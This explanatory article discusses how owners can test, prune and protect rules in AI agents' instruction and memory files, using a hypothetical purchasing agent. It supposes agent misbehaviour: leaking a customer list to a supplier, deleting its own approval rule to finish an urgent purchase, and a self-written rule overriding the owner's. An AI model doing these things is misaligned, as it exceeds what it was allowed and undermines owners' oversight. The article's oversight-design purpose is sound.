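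Duplicates can also act as backups. Suppose the agent overlooks any single rule one time in ten, independently of the others. With both rules in the file, it fails to ask about 1 large order in 100, compared with 10 in 100 when only one rule remains. After the owner deletes the duplicate, a test with ten large orders still has a 35% chance of showing no failures. Such backups matter most for weaker models. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, but that it could delete the repetition for the newest ones.

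Removal tests can also miss rare events. Suppose a supplier asks for the customer list in one order out of 1,000, and without R6 the agent would hand it over half the time, an average of one leak per 2,000 orders. A test with 200 ordinary orders has only about a 10% chance of including a leak (1 − 0.9995^200), so R6 would usually look useless. The owner would need about 6,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing one.

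Even if a test of n orders produces no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 200 orders without a failure, the rate could still be 1.5%, or 30 leaks a year for a company that places 2,000 orders a year.

The owner can do much better by staging the rare event. In a simulation with a fake customer list, 20 invented suppliers could each ask for it in a different way. If the agent would leak half the time without R6, the chance of seeing no leak is about one in a million. But even if all 20 requests pass safely, the agent might still leak up to 14% of the time, which is too often to justify deleting R6. The owner also needs to know which event a rule was meant to prevent, and few instruction files record this.

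### Deleting almost everything

Anthropic removed rules on a much larger scale when it cut Claude Code's system prompt by over 80% for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It announced the cut in July 2026 and reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The company had concluded that it was constraining these models too much. In transcripts of its staff's work, it found conflicting messages within a single request, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully first.

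Some of that 80% was replaced or moved rather than repealed. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to match the surrounding code. It also moved its guidance on code review and verification into skills, and made some tools' full descriptions load only when Claude searches for them. Anthropic hasn't published how much of the text it deleted outright.

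Coding evaluations also don't measure safety. Anthropic says it wrote some of the strict guidance to prevent worst-case outcomes such as deleting files. An agent that wrongly deleted a user's files once in 10,000 sessions would score almost the same on ordinary coding tasks as one that never did. Anthropic may have tested for this separately, but the announcement includes no such results.

Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, advised users to go further and delete their CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks (scripts that run automatically at fixed moments) every six months to see what the model does. He said this in a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, quoted in a newsletter by Hills. *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (Vonk, 2026) recommends deleting everything at once, doing real work, noting where the model fails, and restoring a line only when the same failure keeps happening. Cherny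 also said that the model was slightly more intelligent without the prompts. As Vonk points out, Anthropic published no table of results to support this, and its written claim of no measurable loss is more modest.

Deleting everything avoids the problem with duplicates. If R1 and its copy both disappear, the agent stops asking about large orders, and the owner can restore one of them. It also takes much less work than testing every rule. But the method handles rare events badly. The agent could work for months without R6 before a supplier asked for the list, and one leak would do lasting harm. Deleting hooks is riskier still, since a hook can enforce a check even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

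Vonk adapted the advice by sorting the rules first. Vonk keeps facts about the project, since the model can't infer them. The checks that an article must pass before publication also stay, because Vonk regards them as "policy with tests underneath" and sees no reason to relax them when the model improves. Vonk removes all the corrections to the model's behavior at once for a week's trial.

The evidence from public repositories is less favourable to wholesale deletion. In the 11 projects where Chakrabarti compared real files before and after a rewrite, the rewrites lowered compliance by about 4.5 percentage points, and files in the wider sample usually started growing again. Chakrabarti suspects that wrongly deleting rules caused failures, which prompted people to write the rules again. However, the comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the tasks, whereas Anthropic shortened its prompt only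 for much stronger models. Anthropic also had evaluations to run, while most developers who rewrite a file probably don't. Some regrowth is part of Cherny's method anyway, and it would count against the method only if the restored rules were no more useful than the deleted ones, which nobody has measured.

Both results are compatible with the view that strong models need fewer behavioral rules, though rule sets may not keep shrinking. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar recalls that prompts were short for early models, grew longer as models understood them better, and are now getting shorter again. It is therefore better to review rules when the model changes than on a fixed date. In *I Am Morally Opposed to Updating My CLAUDE.md*, Jacobs (2026) complains that the model improves every four months while the rules stay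 "frozen at whatever it was bad at last spring", and half-jokingly proposes writing no rules.

### Asking the software for advice

Claude Code's /doctor command is meant to help users shorten their skills and CLAUDE.md files. Anthropic describes it in the documentation as a check-up that finds installation and configuration problems and can fix them. A September 2026 version added an audit for instructions written for older models.

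*Claude Code now audits your instructions for old prompting habits* (Vonk, 2026) examines the guide behind a similar audit for app developers and assumes that Claude Code's audit uses the same criteria. The guide treats "Be thorough. Do not be lazy." as outdated, along with rules that turn one session's mistake into a permanent ban. It recommends keeping the reasons for rules but removing the history of incidents. Vonk found this distinction hard to apply, because a note that image alt text went missing on 13 August is history but also identifies the field that the next session should check. Chakrabarti's experiments suggest keeping the incident in a comment that the maintainer reads and the working agent doesn't.

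According to the guide, users should compare a model's behavior before and after each change, because asking the model whether it needs a rule is not a measurement. The software engineer Addy Osmani runs /doctor every few weeks and reviews the agent's memory separately. He adds in *Audit your Agent files* (2026) that many developers are afraid to delete anything because they have no easy way to restore it. Keeping old versions lets a developer restore the text, but the developer still has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which missing rule caused it.

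### How governments review old regulations

Governments have tried several ways of going back over rules already in force, which they call retrospective review. The results below are mostly the governments' own figures:

| Programme | Who reviewed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulatory Flexibility Act | The agency that issued the rule | Within ten years, for rules with a large effect on many small businesses | Mostly no change |
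| US military base closures | An independent commission in most rounds | Five rounds, 1988–2005 | About 350 bases and smaller sites closed |
| South Korea | Ministries, with a presidential target of half | 1998 | About 5,400 of 11,000 regulations removed |
| Netherlands | Ministries, with an independent watchdog | 2003–2007 | Estimated paperwork costs cut by 25% |
| UK Red Tape Challenge | Ministers, after comments from the public | 2011–2014 | Plans to scrap or amend over 3,000 regulations |

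American agencies can find bad rules when they look for them. After President Obama ordered a round of reviews in 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted milk containers from its oil-spill rules, which had covered milk because of its fat. The agency estimated that this would save the dairy industry over $140 million a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that more than 90 percent of the completed reviews in this round had led agencies to revise, clarify or remove text. But in 2007 the office had found that reviews required by law, including those under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, most often led to no change. The federal code as a whole kept growing. McLaughlin and Williams conclude in *The Consequences of Regulatory Accumulation and a Proposed Solution* that the United States has no working, systematic process for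 finding obsolete regulations. They blame vague criteria, special interests and agency budgets that depend on how many rules the agency enforces.

South Korea made a much deeper cut, but the number of regulations grew back. By 2014 the government's register held about 15,000, although changes in the counting make the comparison with earlier totals rough. Instruction files grow back similarly after a rewrite.

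The Dutch programme estimated the cost of each requirement by multiplying four numbers:

yearly cost = hourly wage × hours × number of businesses × times per year

If a form takes two hours at €40 an hour and 5,000 businesses file it four times a year, it costs them €1.6 million a year. Asking for it only once a year would save €1.2 million without repealing anything. A 25% fall in this cost therefore doesn't mean there are a quarter fewer rules. The cost figure also leaves out what the forms achieve.

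McLaughlin and Williams propose dealing with regulations the way America closed military bases. Members of Congress usually defend the base in their own district, so a commission drew up a single list of bases to close, and Congress could only reject the whole list or let it pass. The commission for regulations would have seven members and be appointed every five years. Its lists would have to be long enough to spread the costs and benefits widely, so that individual politicians had less reason to object.

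A single vote on the whole list would be a mistake for agents. No lobby defends the purchasing agent's rules, so the vote solves no problem, and it stops the owner from judging each deletion separately. If an agent proposed 40 deletions as a package, the owner could save R6 only by rejecting the other 39 deletions too. The useful part of the model is the independent reviewer with a clear test. An agent that wrote a rule or finds it inconvenient is poorly placed to judge it.

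### The case for protected rules

Making R1 and R6 protected rules, which the agent can't change or delete without approval, is similar to what lawyers call entrenchment, where a constitution makes some laws harder to change. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that would affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy.

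The main argument for entrenchment is that a majority may want to remove a safeguard just when it is needed. An agent can be in the same position. R1 doesn't affect a $40 order, so it constrains the agent only when a purchase is large enough for the owner to want a say. If the agent could delete R1 to finish an urgent purchase, the rule would give little protection.

Entrenchment also makes the constitution prevail over ordinary laws, even later ones. An owner needs this as well as a ban on deletion, because if only the text of R1 is protected, R5 ("Do not ask for confirmation on reorders") can still cancel it for large reorders. The owner should therefore also approve any new rule that limits a protected one. With two protected rules, checking for such limits takes only two comparisons per new rule.

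Neither protection is reliable if it is only another line in the file, since the agent might overlook or edit it. The owner could put R1 and R6 in a file that the agent's account can read but not change, and have a program hold any addition that conflicts with them until the owner decides.

For the remaining rules, a log and an easy way to undo changes may be enough. The log should record the deleted text, its reason, who deleted it and what evidence they used. If deleting R3 ("Always take the cheapest quote") turns out to be a mistake, the owner can restore it. Restoring R6 can't undo the leak of a customer list, so deleting that rule needs prior approval.

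### What can go wrong with approval

Requiring approval for every deletion would soon overload the owner. If an agent proposes 40 deletions a week and each takes three minutes to check, the owner spends two hours a week checking. The owner would be tempted to approve deletions without reading them. Hospitals have had a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but a doctor who dismisses nearly all of them may also dismiss an important one.

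Software can reduce the number of approval requests by learning from past decisions. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format in which storing, forgetting or merging a memory can wait for a person's approval. The reviewer sees how the change would alter the current memory, and the system logs the decision. An optional feature allows a type of change automatically after the reviewer has approved it a set number of times.

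This feature has the same weakness as a removal test for rare events. Suppose one proposed deletion in 100 would be harmful, and the system stops asking after 20 approvals in a row. Even if the reviewer reads every request carefully, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 are all harmless (0.99^20). The system would then let later harmful deletions through without asking. Requiring approval only for deleting a few protected rules, and never automating that approval, would be safer.

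Protected rules can also become outdated. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, from 1791, guarantees a jury in certain federal civil cases worth more than $20, a limit nobody has updated for inflation. Protecting too many rules makes small changes harder. Alabama's constitution of 1901 fixed so many details, including purely local ones, that the state had to amend it more than 900 times. An owner who protected all six purchasing rules would have to approve every change to an arrangement with one supplier.

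### Governed memory in 2026

Several projects from 2026 try to give owners more control over what an agent stores, or test how much control owners have. Most deal with memories in general, so their results apply only indirectly to rules.

Zhang and colleagues built an audit into MemoSync, their tool for developers. After the agent finishes a turn, a separate branch of the conversation checks each memory the agent received. It reports whether the memory was violated, shaped the work, didn't apply, or had no visible effect. In one example, the audit found that an agent had entered an amount as 12.5 when a stored rule required whole cents. The developer can then make that rule mandatory for the next turn and review suggested changes to the stored text. Such records would help a reviewer find unused rules, though R6 could show no visible effect for years and still be necessary.

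*Always-On Agents* found that users of deployed products can often inspect or delete memories. They can rarely trace a new memory to the earlier ones it came from, or reverse an outside action that a memory influenced.

Even when the owner decides to delete something, the deletion may not happen. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems by asking them to forget facts that they demonstrably knew. The best, MilaMem, erased 47% of them, and another, Letta, erased 19%. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that some systems didn't behave as documented when an organisation replaced an old policy. According to its paper, mem0 deletes a memory that a newer one contradicts. In the tests, mem0 kept the old memory with an expiry marker when the researchers inserted the policies directly, and didn't revoke it at all when they inserted them indirectly. The old policies would have permitted actions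 that the new ones banned, such as deleting audit logs after 24 hours. An owner should therefore check that a deleted rule is gone, including from the agent's notes and skills.

*LEDGER* (2026) describes a memory system designed to guarantee several of these properties under stated assumptions. The system never returns a fact the user has asked it to forget, unless the user states it again, and a less trusted source, such as the agent's own guess, can't override the user. In the purchasing file, the second property would stop R5, the agent's broad reading of one remark, from overriding R1.

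Restoring an old version can bring back rules that the owner has since deleted. Suppose the owner deletes R5 on 1 October and then, on 10 October, restores the file from 20 September to recover the wording of R2. R5 returns as well. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) defines rollback so that the system reapplies later deletions to the restored version. The history of changes stays complete because the system only adds to it.

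### A routine that never ran

An owner also has to check that the upkeep happens. Ikeda and Ishikawa audited Lita, a companion agent they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues in Japan, in *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026). Lita stored observations about each user and notes about how it was changing, and gave every entry a confidence score of 0.3. A later matching entry was supposed to raise that score by 0.1, and a contradiction to lower it by 0.15. When the memory was full, the software was meant to drop the lowest-scoring entry.

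None of this worked, because the software compared entries by splitting each text at the spaces and looking for at least three words in common. Japanese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as a single long word. Among the last 50 notes Lita had about itself, no two had a "word" in common. Across 586 entries of both kinds, no score ever changed, and the routine for weakening contradicted memories never ran. The code also had routines for pruning weak entries and for weekly consolidation, but nothing started them.

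Because all the scores were equal, the software dropped the oldest entry whenever it ran out of space. It discarded 73.6% of its observations about users and lost the most about those who talked to it most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the quietest.

The participants couldn't have known about the fault, because the list they could request of what Lita remembered about them didn't show what it had discarded. They rated its memory of past conversations, which did work, fairly well. They gave its understanding of their interests a middling score, although most of the observations behind that understanding were gone. Ikeda and Ishikawa discovered the fault only about four months after the trial.

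This is one small system, so it provides little evidence of how common such faults are. But an owner could have caught this fault in minutes by deliberately entering a duplicate and a contradiction and checking whether the scores changed. Logging how many rules each review examined, changed and deleted would also help, since a long run of zeros is a reason to check the code.

Repairing the comparison would not have settled which entries to merge. GPT-4o judged about a quarter of Lita's notes about itself to be redundant, but when two people judged 100 pairs of notes using the same instructions, they agreed on 58, hardly better than chance. Purchasing rules are more precise than notes about an agent's personality, but this result is still a reason not to let a single reviewer, human or model, delete rules merely because they look redundant.

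### Protecting R1 and R6

The purchasing agent's owner could protect the two rules like this:

| | R1: ask above $500 | R6: protect the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Control outside the file | The payment system requires the owner's code above $500 | The agent's account can't open the list |
| Staged test | Large orders, including reorders | Requests for the list from invented suppliers |
| Who approves a change | The owner | The owner |
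| Possible sign that it is outdated | The owner approves every request for a year | A supplier needs customers' addresses for deliveries |

The outside controls matter more than the wording of the rules because they still work if the agent misreads or loses a rule. The owner should keep the written rules even if a removal test, run with those controls in place, suggests they are surplus. The rules total only 12 words, and R6 would still apply if somebody pasted part of the customer list into an email to the agent.

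After a year of approvals, the owner may have stopped reading the requests, so the approvals don't prove that R1's limit is too low. To test this, the owner could ask a colleague to slip in an order for 500 chairs. If the owner approves it, raising the limit to $1,000 might help by leaving fewer requests to read. If the owner catches it, the year of approvals is better evidence that most smaller purchases don't need checking.

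R6 might need an exception if a supplier starts delivering directly to customers. The agent should then refuse to share the list and explain the problem. It should also propose a narrower rule, such as "Give the delivery supplier only the address for the current order". The owner can approve that wording and give the agent access to one address at a time.
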